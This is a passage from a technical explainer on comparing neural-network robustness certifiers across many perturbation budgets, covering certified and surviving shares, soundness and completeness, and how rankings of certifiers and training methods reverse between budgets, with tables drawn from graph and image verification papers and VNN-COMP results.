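# Comparing robustness certifiers across many perturbation budgets

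## What a certifier decides at one perturbation budget

A robustness certifier tries to prove that a machine-learning model gives the same output for every version of an input within a stated distance of the original. Neural networks that classify images or documents well can still fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to change the model's output. Developers can test for this weakness by attacking their own model, but a model that withstands every attack they try may still fail against a new one. A proof covers every attack within the stated distance, including those not yet invented.

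Most certifiers work on classifiers. A classifier computes a score for each possible class and outputs the class with the highest score, so proving robustness means proving that the same class keeps the highest score under every allowed change to the input. The result depends on the perturbation budget, which is the chosen limit on how much the input can change. Papers often compare two certifiers at a single budget by counting how many inputs each one proves robust, but the ranking can reverse at another budget.

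### The perturbation budget

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change to the input that the analysis allows. For images, it is usually a distance from the original list of pixel values, which are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, describes three common ways to measure this distance: the sum of all the changes (ℓ1), the Euclidean distance (ℓ2), and the largest change to any single value (ℓ∞). For an input with only two values, the inputs within the budget form a diamond, a circle and a square, respectively. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets every colour value in the image change at once by up to 8 of the 255 steps in a standard image file. The same number under ℓ2 would allow far less change, so a budget is hard to interpret without knowing which distance it uses.

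Distances of this kind make no sense for some data, such as a citation network in which each node is a paper, each edge is a citation, and each node has binary features recording which words the paper contains. A graph convolutional network classifies a node from its own features and those of its neighbours. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, point out that a budget below 1 would forbid any change, since a feature can only flip between 0 and 1. They instead count flipped features, with a global limit Q on the total across the node and its neighbourhood and a local limit q on the flips at any one node.

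In their experiments q is 1% of the number of features, or 5 flips per node in PubMed, a citation dataset with 500 features, and 37 in Citeseer, which has 3,703. An attacker with Q = 12 on PubMed therefore has to spread the flips over at least three nodes to use them all. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (Chen, Marussy and colleagues, 2024) uses the same two limits under other symbols. ItVaries only the global limit and keeps the local one fixed, so for graphs "the budget" will mean the global limit.

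For graphs, both papers mainly treat each node as a separate target, so the attacker may pick a different set of flips for each one. An attacker who has to pick one set for the whole graph does much less damage. On Citeseer, Chen and colleagues could not certify any node individually once the budget passed 150 flips, but a certifier for the shared attack still guaranteed that some nodes would keep their labels at a budget of 1,000. The shares defined below all refer to separate targets.

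### Why the exact answer is usually out of reach

Write $f_c(x)$ for the model's score for class $c$ on input $x$, and let $c$ be the class that wins on the original input. The worst-case margin is the smallest lead that $c$ has over any rival, anywhere within the budget:

$$m = \min_{x' \text{ within budget}} \; \min_{c' \neq c} \; \big( f_c(x') - f_{c'}(x') \big)$$

If $m$ is positive, the input is robust at that budget. If $m$ is negative, some allowed change makes another class win.

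Checking every allowed change is infeasible. There are more than 10³⁴ ways to flip 12 of the 3,703 features of a single Citeseer node, even before counting changes to its neighbours, and an image has a continuous range of variants. A certifier instead computes a guaranteed lower bound on $m$. If the bound is positive, $m$ is positive too, which completes the proof.

Chen and colleagues give an example small enough to follow by hand. Two linked nodes, u and v, go through a tiny network with two classes. At node u the lead of the winning class works out as half the sum of two features, one at u and the matching one at v. Both features are 1, so the lead is 1. A single flip can take away at most 0.5, which leaves a positive lead and proves the node robust at budget 1. (At budget 2, with one flip at each node, the lead falls to 0 and there is nothing left to prove.)

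Interval arithmetic, a cruder method, fails to certify the same node at budget 1, even though the node is robust. It keeps a separate minimum and maximum for each quantity in the network. After one flip, the winner's score lies between 1.5 and 3 and the rival's between 1 and 2, so the guaranteed lead is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. No single flip produces both the winner's minimum and the rival's maximum, but the method doesn't track how the two scores vary together, so it can't rule that combination out. A certifier's tightness is how close its bound comes to the true value for a fixed model.

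Finding $m$ exactly is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. Nobody knows a method that avoids exponential running time in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows where the difficulty comes from by turning a logical formula into a network. The formula has $k$ clauses, each requiring at least one of three true-or-false conditions to hold. The network has four ReLU units per clause, and its largest output over all inputs between 0 and 1 is exactly $(k - u)/3$, where $u$ is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied. Anyone who could always find a network's exact maximum could therefore tell whether the formula has a solution, which is a standard hard problem. The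 paper also proves, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that adding small random noise to every weight does not remove the difficulty.

These are worst-case results, and Soltanalian notes that they do not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Exact verification is sometimes feasible. In *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025) built an exact method for graph networks under limits on changed features and edges, and ran it on fraud and biochemical datasets.

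For image classifiers, the best recent evidence comes from the annual competition for verification tools. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report a test of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on six networks trained to be easy to certify. The tool had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 tasks. Although its method is exact, it ran out of time on 2,994 tasks, about 5% overall and 14.33% for the worst network.

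### Certified, surviving and undecided shares

At one budget, each test input falls into one of three groups. For some, the certifier has a proof that no allowed change alters the model's output. For others, someone has found a counterexample, which is an allowed change that does alter it. The rest have neither a proof nor a counterexample.

The certified share is the fraction of inputs proved robust. The surviving share is the fraction for which no counterexample has turned up, and it includes the certified inputs. The true robust share lies between them:

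$$\text{certified share} \;\le\; \text{true robust share} \;\le\; \text{surviving share}$$

Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, state the same interval in terms of attacks. If an attack succeeds on some fraction of the inputs, the robust fraction is at most one minus that fraction. The undecided share is the difference between the two ends of the interval. A better certifier shrinks it by raising the lower end, and a better attack shrinks it by lowering the upper end, without any change to the model.

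At Q = 12, Zügner and Günnemann certified 17% of the nodes for a network with ordinary training on Citeseer and found counterexamples for about two thirds. The surviving share is therefore about a third, and roughly 16% of the nodes are undecided. On Cora-ML, another citation dataset, they certified 54% and found counterexamples for about a quarter, which leaves about 21% undecided. Across their three datasets, the undecided share did not exceed 30% at any budget.

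The share of images left undecided can be large enough to affect which network appears more robust. Ladner and colleagues list two networks for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The tool certified 66.04% of the test images for the first network and timed out on 6.58%. For a wider version of the network, it certified 60.28% and timed out on 14.33%. Counting the timeouts as possibly robust gives ranges of 66.04–72.62% for the first network and 60.28–74.61% for the wider one. The second range contains the first, so the wider network may well be the more robust of the two.

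Those CIFAR-10 figures include an image only if the model also classifies it correctly. Chen and colleagues count a node as robust whenever its predicted label stays the same, right or wrong. Both conventions are common, but wrong predictions that stay the same under perturbation raise a model's score only under the second.

### Sound and complete, in two vocabularies

Chen and colleagues call a certifier **sound** if every input it flags as robust is robust, and **complete** if it flags every robust input. The share of inputs flagged by a sound certifier is therefore a lower bound on the true robust share, and the share flagged by a complete one is an upper bound. A certifier that is both classifies every input correctly, so the two bounds are equal.

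Neither property is worth much alone, since a procedure that flags nothing as robust is sound and one that flags everything is complete. The definition of completeness is useful because it covers the search for counterexamples. When Chen and colleagues' method fails to certify a node, it runs the real network on the flips that did most to lower its bound. If the label changes, the node has a counterexample; otherwise, it stays on the list of possibly robust nodes. That list contains every robust node, because a robust node has no counterexample, so this search meets the definition of a complete "certifier" even though it doesn't prove any node robust.

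This usage collides with a more common one. In most of the verification literature a "complete verifier" is a method that always decides. Maleki and Adibi describe such methods as returning a definite yes or no, given enough time. Li and colleagues call a method complete if the answer "not verified" guarantees that an adversarial example exists. Logically that is the same condition as Chen and colleagues' completeness, turned around, but Li and colleagues impose it on methods that are already sound. A complete verifier in the usual sense is therefore sound *and* complete in the sense of Chen and colleagues. Someone who reads "complete" in the graph paper and assumes the usual meaning would take an upper bound for an exact answer. In what follows, "certifier" on its own means a sound procedure, and the upper bound comes from a separate search for counterexamples. (Randomized smoothing, which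 certifies a noise-averaged version of the model, offers soundness only with high probability.)

A counterexample can be checked by running the model on it, but the soundness of a robustness proof depends on both the certifier's mathematics and its code. The competition organisers note that they generally do not know the right answer to a task in advance. When two tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues tightened the check by requiring the altered input to lie within the budget with no numerical tolerance. Tolerance would in effect enlarge the budget, so one tool could correctly prove a property for the stated budget while another found an accepted counterexample just outside it. They counted 94 results from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, that were wrong or lacked the required counterexample, and one from α,β-CROWN.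 To catch tools that wrongly certify robustness, one of the competition's benchmarks uses networks with planted counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find. If a certifier has a bug of this kind, its certified share is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the share of inputs for which the model is robust.

### The certified radius and the falling curve

The certified radius of an input is the largest budget at which the certifier proves the input robust. If the budget is a distance, the radius is a length. If the budget is a number of flipped features, the radius is a whole number, which Chen and colleagues call the maximum robust limit. They find it by raising the global limit one flip at a time until the certifier fails, then stepping back by one. This gives the largest certified budget only if the certifier never fails at one budget and then succeeds at a higher one,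 which could happen if its optimiser sometimes fails to converge.

The certified radius depends on the certifier as well as the input. Li and colleagues report that a standard linear programming relaxation usually certifies a radius 1.5 to 5 times smaller than an exact method does. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a constant fraction of the exact radius.

Every change allowed at budget 5 is also allowed at budget 6, so a proof at 6 covers 5 and everything below it. This is what turns a list of radii into a curve. At budget $b$, the certified share is the fraction of inputs whose certified radius is at least $b$:

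$$\text{certified share at } b = \frac{\text{number of inputs with certified radius} \ge b}{\text{number of inputs}}$$

As $b$ grows, inputs can lose certification but never gain it, so the certified curve can only stay level or fall. In Chen and colleagues' results for their tightest certifier on Citeseer, it falls from 86.96% at one flip to 21.56% at ten, 3.41% at twenty and 0.97% at thirty. The surviving curve also can only stay level or fall, because a counterexample that needs three flips is still available to an attacker who has four.

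### A running example

The calculations in later sections use a made-up example with one model, five test inputs, and whole-number budgets from 1 to 10. An attack has searched for counterexamples at every budget, and two certifiers, A and B, have each produced a certified radius for every input. An entry of 11 in the second column means that the attack found no counterexample up to budget 10.

| Input | First counterexample at budget | Certified radius, A | Certified radius, B |
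|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 11 | 5 | 9 |

Certifier A proves input 1 robust up to budget 2, and the attack breaks it at 3, so no budget is left undecided for that input. Certifier B cannot certify input 1 even at budget 1. On input 4, A proves robustness only up to budget 4 and the attack succeeds only at 9, so A leaves budgets 5 to 8 undecided, and B certifies two of those four.

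Counting the inputs at each budget gives the shares.

| Budget | Certified share, A | Certified share, B | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| 3 | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| 4 | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| 5 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 6 | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| 7 | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| 8 | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| 9 | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 20% |

A leads at budgets 1 to 3, where its certified share equals the surviving share. The true robust share is therefore known exactly at these budgets, and no other certifier could do better. The two tie at budget 4, where both certify only inputs 4 and 5. B leads at budgets 5 to 9, and its certified share equals the surviving share at 6 and 9. At budget 10, neither certifies any input, and input 5, which the attack has not broken, stays undecided.

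## Comparing certifiers at a single budget

In the running example, certifier A does better at budget 2 and certifier B does better at budget 7. The ranking of real certifiers, or of real networks, can also change with the budget, and a table that reports only one budget can't show this.

### The two usual numbers

Maleki, Adibi and colleagues describe two ways of scoring a certifier. One compares the lower bounds that different methods compute on the worst-case margin $m$ for a single input, network and budget. The highest bound is the tightest. In the two-node example of Chen and colleagues, their method obtains a bound of 0.5, which is 1 higher than the −0.5 obtained by interval arithmetic.

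That gap matters only because one bound is above zero and the other is below it. Bounds of 2.5 and 1.5 are just as far apart, but both would certify the node. The scale is also arbitrary. Multiplying every weight and bias in the network's last layer by ten makes the bounds and the gap ten times larger without changing any predictions. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues note that researchers seldom use this number to compare methods. It is still useful for developing a certifier, because it can show improvements too small to change any verdict.

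Papers far more often report the certified share at a conventional budget. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of methods for training certifiable networks, uses the standard ℓ∞ budgets: 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and 1/255 for TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes).

The certified share depends on how robust the network is, how tight the certifier is, and how well the two suit each other, and this last factor can outweigh the others. Mao and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples, and it withstood their attacks at 2/255 on 72.41% of the test images. Their certifier, with 1,000 seconds per image, could not certify any of the first ten. They trained another network on bounds from interval arithmetic (interval bound propagation, or IBP). It withstood attacks on only 56.10% of the images, but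 the certifier proved 55.99% robust. The second network therefore has a much higher certified share, although attacks succeed on more of its images. A comparison of certifiers has to use the same network throughout, and a comparison of training methods has to use the same certifier.

### Rankings that reverse

Chen and colleagues ran four certifiers on the same trained graph networks, so any difference in the certified share comes from the certifier. Interval uses a version of interval arithmetic. Dual is the optimisation method of Zügner and Günnemann. Poly-Max and Poly-TopK are Chen and colleagues' own methods, which keep linear inequalities in the input features and so track how the class scores vary together. Both begin with a rough interval step, which is faster in Poly-Max and more precise in Poly-TopK. The table gives the certified share, in per cent, at four budgets.

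| Dataset | Flips allowed | Interval | Dual | Poly-Max | Poly-TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 1 | 75.75 | 86.90 | 86.96 | 86.96 |
| Citeseer | 10 | 2.14 | 21.38 | 18.72 | 21.56 |
| Citeseer | 20 | 0.03 | 3.32 | 2.14 | 3.41 |
| Citeseer | 30 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Cora | 1 | 86.38 | 93.69 | 93.69 | 93.69 |
| Cora | 10 | 13.72 | 55.03 | 51.39 | 55.16 |
| Cora | 20 | 1.27 | 26.61 | 19.60 | 27.15 |
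| Cora | 30 | 0.13 | 11.22 | 5.84 | 11.45 |
| PubMed | 1 | 73.65 | 84.97 | 85.32 | 85.32 |
| PubMed | 10 | 2.23 | 12.94 | 9.24 | 13.60 |
| PubMed | 20 | 0.06 | 4.22 | 1.85 | 4.70 |
| PubMed | 30 | 0.01 | 1.66 | 0.44 | 1.97 |

On PubMed, Poly-Max beats Dual at budget 1, by 85.32% to 84.97%, but loses at budget 10, by 9.24% to 12.94%. PubMed has more than 19,000 nodes, so the lead at budget 1 is roughly 70 nodes and the deficit at budget 10 is roughly 700. The same reversal occurs on Citeseer, where the lead at budget 1 is about two nodes.

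Poly-Max and Poly-TopK tie at budget 1 on all three datasets, and their names suggest why. Max may count every flip as doing as much damage as the worst single flip, while TopK may add up the largest individual effects. If so, the two rules agree when there is only one flip and differ more as the budget grows.

The reversal affects only one of the six pairs. In every row, Poly-TopK is first or tied for first and Interval is last. A comparison at budget 10, 20 or 30 on any dataset would have been enough to identify the tightest of the four certifiers.

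The ranking of trained networks also changes with the budget, sometimes by wide margins. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked several small CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞ and recorded the robust error, which is the share of test images that a network misclassifies either unchanged or after an allowed change. The table shows four networks trained for robustness. AT is adversarial training, and KW, named after Kolter and Wong, minimises a provable bound on the worst-case loss. The two MMR methods push decision boundaries away from the training images, one in combination with adversarial training and the other for two distances at once.

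| Budget | AT | KW | MMR + AT | MMR-UNIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 38% | 43% | 42% | 54% |
| 4/255 | 68% | 57% | 63% | 74% |
| 8/255 | 92% | 73% | 84% | 91% |

Adversarial training is the best of the four at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. Compared with adversarial training, KW's error is 5 points higher at the smallest budget, 11 points lower at the middle one and 19 points lower at the largest. All three budgets are in the range CIFAR-10 papers normally use. These errors come from attacks, so the true errors may be higher. But the order of these two at 1/255 would be wrong only if the attack missed at least 5 points more error on the adversarially trained network than on KW.

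Newer networks show the same instability. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks defended networks by how well they withstand a standard set of attacks at one reference budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that moving away from that budget changes the rank of nearly every defence. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, 17 defences moved by at least five places, and on ImageNet under ℓ∞, all ten networks moved by at least two. This evidence also comes from attacks, so it concerns the surviving share.

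The ranking of training methods by certified share can also reverse when the budget changes. CROWN-IBP is a variant of IBP that tightens the interval bounds with linear inequalities. In the CIFAR-10 results of Mao and colleagues, CROWN-IBP beats IBP at 2/255 (57.11% to 55.99%) but trails it at 8/255 (32.59% to 35.28%). An earlier paper, *Certified Training* (2022), reports a larger difference between budgets. Two methods that mix adversarial and provable training came close to the paper's own method, SABR, at 2/255, but reached only 27.5% and 27.9% at 8/255, against 35.1% for SABR. These comparisons use a separate network trained for each budget, so they show that the best training method depends on the budget, not that the curves of two fixed networks cross.

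Risse and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how many times two robust error curves can cross. For any two finite sets of budgets with no budget in common, they construct a data distribution and two classifiers such that one classifier has the lower robust error at every budget in the first set and the other has the lower robust error at every budget in the second.

A small version of the construction has seven data points on a line. Three class 0 points lie at −4.5, −6.5 and −6.5, and four class 1 points lie at 5.5, 5.5, 7.5 and 7.5. The first classifier assigns class 1 to everything from −4 upwards, and the second does so from +4 upwards. Both classify all seven points correctly. With a budget of 4 or less, an attacker can fool the first classifier only on the class 0 points, which are 0.5, 2.5 and 2.5 away from its boundary. The attacker can fool the second only on the class 1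 points, which are 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5 away from its boundary.

| Budget | Errors, first classifier | Errors, second classifier | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | second |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | first |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | second |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | first |

The gap between −4 and +4 separates the two groups of points, so each group affects only one classifier's curve. Adding points at suitable distances can produce any number of reversals. The same arithmetic applies to two certifiers on one network if their certified radii interleave in this pattern.

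The theorem rules out any general guarantee that a ranking at some budgets holds at others. It doesn't show how often real curves cross, because both the data and the classifiers were chosen for the proof. The measured reversals are better evidence of how often that happens.

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, had already proposed plotting robustness against the budget instead of using what they call "point-wise" measures. Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, and found that twelve gave results for a single budget, five for a handful, and five for an extensive range. Three of those last five were about randomized smoothing, which automatically yields a certified radius for each input.

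### Budgets that barely separate the methods

A ranking can also be uninformative because the budget is too easy or too hard. On Citeseer at one flip, three of the four certifiers lie within 0.06 points of each other. At 30 flips, all four certify less than 1% of the nodes. At ten flips, the certified shares range from 2.14% to 21.56%.

Certifiers' results are close together at both small and large budgets. A certified share cannot exceed the surviving share, so at a small budget the good certifiers all come close to that limit. At a large budget, their certified shares are all close to zero, either because few inputs are robust or because no method can prove the inputs' robustness. The ratios between certifiers can still be large near zero. On PubMed at 30 flips, for example, Poly-TopK certifies more than four times as many nodes as Poly-Max, but such ratios are based on a small part of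 the test set.

Image certifiers run into the same ceiling. *FocusBranch* (2026) presents a method for budgets that count altered pixels. It verifies 99.8% of the candidate instances at three pixels, 98.8% at four and 86.6% at five. At three pixels, a rival could improve on it by at most 0.2 percentage points. The paper tests two of its harder networks only at three pixels, so the three rates don't show how performance changes with budget on a fixed set of networks.

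Conventional budgets can fail to separate methods even when the shares are far from 0% and 100%. Mao and colleagues compare six certified-training methods on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, five of the six lie between 35.11% and 35.41%, a spread of about 30 images in 10,000. At 2/255, the same five range from 55.99% to 64.41%. The five networks trained for 8/255 still differ in their accuracy on unaltered images (budget zero), which ranges from 48.51% to 54.28%.

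Authors sometimes choose a budget because it separates the methods. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) studies why training with tighter bounds often produces networks with lower certified robustness. Its main text reports only the large budgets, 0.3 for the MNIST-style datasets and 8/255 for colour images, because the differences are clearest there. An appendix reports results at 0.1 and 0.2 for the MNIST-style datasets and explains that the effect rarely appears at such small budgets. This is a reasonable way to study an effect, and the paper is open about it, but a reader who saw only the main results would overestimate how general the effect is.

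In the worst case, a small change in the budget can reverse the result. Göpfert and colleagues construct a classifier with a curved boundary and place every data point at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from that boundary. The robust error is 0% at any budget below 1 and 100% from 1 upwards, so evaluations at 0.99 and 1.01 would lead to opposite conclusions about the classifier.

### Tuning to the tested budget

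When everyone tests at the same budget, developers can improve their score at that budget without improving much else. Risse and colleagues describe how a training method might do this by moving the decision boundary only just beyond the tested distance from the training points. The robust error at that budget falls, but slightly larger perturbations still succeed.

They looked for signs of this in networks trained with MMR + AT. The networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, were trained for a budget of 0.1, and both error curves change slope at about 0.1. They say only that this could be a sign of overfitting to the budget. If the explanation is right, the curves should bend at the training budget, but they report no such bend for the other two datasets in the plot, traffic signs and CIFAR-10. With a bend reported for two of the four datasets, the mechanism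 is plausible but has only modest support. Plotting error over many budgets can reveal such tuning, though it can't prevent it.

There is firmer evidence that researchers adjust their methods for each budget. According to Mao and colleagues, SABR has an extra step for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 only, which shrinks the output of every ReLU unit towards zero. MTL-IBP, another leading method, uses a larger attack radius in training for that setting. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) calls CIFAR-10 at 2/255 a special case, because training purely on linear bounds works better than IBP there but usually does worse elsewhere. For MNIST, the paper trains at 0.2 to test at 0.1, and at 0.4 to test at 0.3, with the stated aim of reducing overfitting. These adjustments are not improper, but they mean that when a table lists such a method at both 2/255 and 8/255, the figures come from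 two different configurations under one name.

Training a network for a large budget can also lower its certified accuracy at small ones. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023) point out in *Adaptive Certified Training* that certified training achieves high certified accuracy at certain large budgets but often loses accuracy on unaltered images. The network that Mao and colleagues trained with MTL-IBP for 8/255 classifies 54.28% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, so its certified accuracy at 2/255 can't be higher than that, whichever certifier is used. The network they trained for 2/255 reaches a certified accuracy of 64.41% at that budget, which is at least 10 percentage points higher than the first network's.

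Uneven tuning can also distort the comparison at the tested budget itself. Mao and colleagues found that papers often quote old baseline figures obtained with different certifiers and poorly chosen settings. For MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the published lead of the best methods over IBP was 0.52 points. It shrank to 0.15 points when Mao and colleagues tuned every method with the same care.

As with training, a developer who selects a certifier's settings at one budget can make a poor choice for the others. On PubMed, for example, Poly-Max certifies about a third fewer nodes than Poly-TopK at ten flips. At one flip, the two certify the same share and Poly-Max is faster, so a developer who looked only at that budget would probably choose Poly-Max.

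Tuning is also an issue in the annual verification competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) states that participants chose their tools' parameters before the final test sets became public. In 2026, tool authors again supplied the parameters. The NNV team tailored its approach to each benchmark, while the NeuralSAT team says that its tool needs no tuning. Ladner and colleagues list less tuning among their ideas for future competitions. Neither report separates tuning to a budget from tuning to a network, so how much certifiers gain from tuning to a budget remains unknown.

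### The case for a fixed budget

The most practical argument for using a single budget is that it takes less computation. The usual way to find an input's certified radius, according to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), is to call the verifier repeatedly in a binary search. Finding the radius among the sixteen values from 0 to 15/255 takes four calls, while checking a fixed budget takes one.

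Each call to an exact method can be slow. In the 2026 test of α,β-CROWN, which used one budget for each network, the timeouts alone add up to almost 35 days of computing. Attacks are also computationally demanding, and Risse and colleagues list how much computing the curves take for large networks as a limitation of their proposal.

A fixed budget also lets research groups build on each other's results. Mao and colleagues could compare their retrained baselines with the published figures only because earlier papers had used the same five combinations of dataset and budget. If every paper had picked its own budgets, the weak baselines would have been harder to detect.

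Some applications do fix the budget. ACAS Xu, a long-standing benchmark in the competition, consists of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its ten properties specify ranges for quantities that describe the situation in the air and a requirement that the network's advice must meet everywhere in those ranges. An engineer with such a specification has little reason to ask which tool would perform better on a region half the size.

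The usual budgets for images have no such origin. Risse and colleagues found no stated reasons for the canonical values, so they measured how close together images of different classes lie in each dataset. Under ℓ∞, the closest such pair is 0.88 apart in their MNIST sample but only 0.07 apart among the German traffic signs. A budget of 0.3 therefore makes sense for the digits, but on the traffic signs it would let an attacker turn some images of one sign into genuine images of another, so no classifier could be both correct and robust on all of them.

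### How the 2026 competition sets its budgets

VNN-COMP 2026 has no common perturbation budget. Each benchmark's proposer chooses its networks, inputs, budgets and time limits, subject to a cap on total running time. Ladner and colleagues document a wide range of choices.

| Benchmark | Budgets or input ranges | How the proposers chose the instances |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 1/255 | dropped images with a known counterexample or an easy proof, then sampled 100 per network |
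| Networks from certified training | ℓ∞, 1/255, 2/255 or 8/255, matching the training | sampled by how long α,β-CROWN had needed |
| Traffic signs | ℓ∞, 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 | three random images per network, each at all five budgets |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | changes of 5% to 40% in 2 to 16 inputs (robustness properties) | random test points |
| Power-grid predictions | varies | adjusted the budget and the tolerance by checking whether a simple attack succeeded easily |
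| ACAS Xu | fixed ranges of aircraft states | the original ten properties |

Several of these choices make the tasks hard enough to show differences between the tools, which also matters to the organisers. One entrant, SuperSimple, is deliberately basic and runs a standard attack followed by a standard bound. If it solves nearly all of a benchmark, the benchmark has become too easy to be a useful measure of progress. In 2026, SuperSimple solved 1,551 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, compared with 3,164 for the winner.

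Because the tasks are selected for difficulty, the fraction that a tool solves is not the certified share of any network. In the benchmark from certified training, α,β-CROWN had previously timed out on three of the ten tasks for each network, compared with about 5% of all test images. The scores also differ from the certified share because a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer and gets nothing for a timeout. The best tool on each benchmark then receives 100, and the others receive a proportion of that.

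Even the traffic-sign benchmark, which covers five budgets, combines the results into one score. A tool that did well at budget 1 and badly at budget 15 could tie with a tool that did the reverse. The organisers publish the results for every task, so anyone can split the score by budget, but the ranking reflects performance on a mixed collection of hard problems. It is good evidence about which verifier to try first, but not enough to choose one for a particular network and range of budgets.

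### When one budget is enough

One budget is enough when the application fixes it and the conclusion applies only to that budget. If a supplier guarantees that a sensor's error stays below 1% of its range, the certifier that proves more inputs robust at 1% is the better one for that sensor. The reason for the budget should be independent of the results, and ideally the evaluator should state it before running any certifier. The evaluator should also check that the shares of inputs proved robust aren't all close to the maximum or to zero, because a lead of two nodes on Citeseer, for example, would be too small to justify choosing one certifier over another.

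One budget can also be enough when a proof shows that one certifier's bound is never looser than another's. The first certifier then dominates the second, and a measurement at one budget only shows how large its lead is there. A lead observed at a few budgets is weaker evidence than such a proof, as the theorem of Risse and colleagues shows.

The share of inputs a certifier proves robust never rises as the budget grows, so a measurement at one budget limits the possible results at others. A certifier that proves 60% of inputs robust at 8/255 proves at least 60% at every smaller budget and at most 60% at every larger one. If a second certifier proves 50% robust at 2/255, the first is ahead at every budget from 2/255 to 8/255, because it proves at least 60% throughout that range and the second proves at most 50%. The two measurements don't determine which certifier is ahead below 2/255 or above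 8/255.

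## Setting up a comparison over many budgets

Testing more budgets shows parts of the curves that one or two measurements miss. The results are comparable only if the certifier and the budget are the only things that change between runs. Most of the decisions that ensure this come before the first run: which model and inputs to use, which attack to use for the upper bound, and which budgets to test.

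### The model and the inputs

The ranking of certifiers, like the ranking of models, can depend on how well each certifier suits each model. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018) ran three certifiers on three MNIST networks at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. LP-cert bounds the worst case with a linear program. SDP-cert uses a semidefinite program, which takes more computation to solve. Grad-cert uses the largest gradient of the network's output and works only for two-layer networks.

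Grad-NN was trained to minimise Grad-cert's bound, and LP-NN to minimise LP-cert's. The third network, PGD-NN, was trained adversarially with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack. The table gives the certified shares and, in the last row, the share that survived a PGD attack.

| | Grad-NN | LP-NN | PGD-NN |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP-cert | 3% | 78% | 0% |
| Grad-cert | 65% | 7% | not applicable |
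| SDP-cert | 80% | 80% | 82% |
| Surviving share | 85% | 82% | 91% |

An evaluator who tested only LP-NN would find LP-cert almost as good as SDP-cert and far better than Grad-cert. On Grad-NN, however, LP-cert comes last by a wide margin. An evaluator who used only LP-cert would also rate LP-NN 75 points more robust than Grad-NN, although SDP-cert and the attack together show that the true robust share is between 80% and 85% for both networks.

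The linear program is loose on some networks because it treats each ReLU unit separately. The paper illustrates this with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −ε and ε, and two units that compute ReLU($x_1 + x_2$) and ReLU($x_1 - x_2$). The true maximum of their sum is 2ε. The linear program lets each unit's output rise to half its input plus ε, which gives a bound of 3ε. This slack disappears for any unit whose input can't change sign within the budget, because the unit is then linear. Training against the linear program's bound favours networks with little slack, but other training methods may leave a lot.

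Maleki and Adibi repeated part of this experiment in 2026, with the same two kinds of two-layer network and the same budget. LP-cert certified 42% of the inputs on Grad-NN and 82% on LP-NN, while SDP-cert certified 88% on both. The pattern is the same as in 2018, but LP-cert's result on Grad-NN is 39 points higher. The attack also succeeded less often, so the test images or the networks may have differed. Figures from two papers therefore don't belong in one comparison, even if the dataset, budget and network names match.

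The share of images certified robust and the share that survive an attack can move in opposite directions, as in the CIFAR-10 results of Mao and colleagues. In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020), training with larger perturbations raised the share of images the verifier could prove robust at the smallest budget, but lowered accuracy under a PGD attack at that budget.

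A ranking of certifiers that all ran on the same network may hold only for that network, so it is better to repeat the comparison on several models, including at least one whose training favoured none of the certifiers. The inputs also have to be the same at every budget. They should be the whole test set or a random sample from it, and a single rule for handling inputs that the model misclassifies should be fixed in advance.

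### Smoothed models

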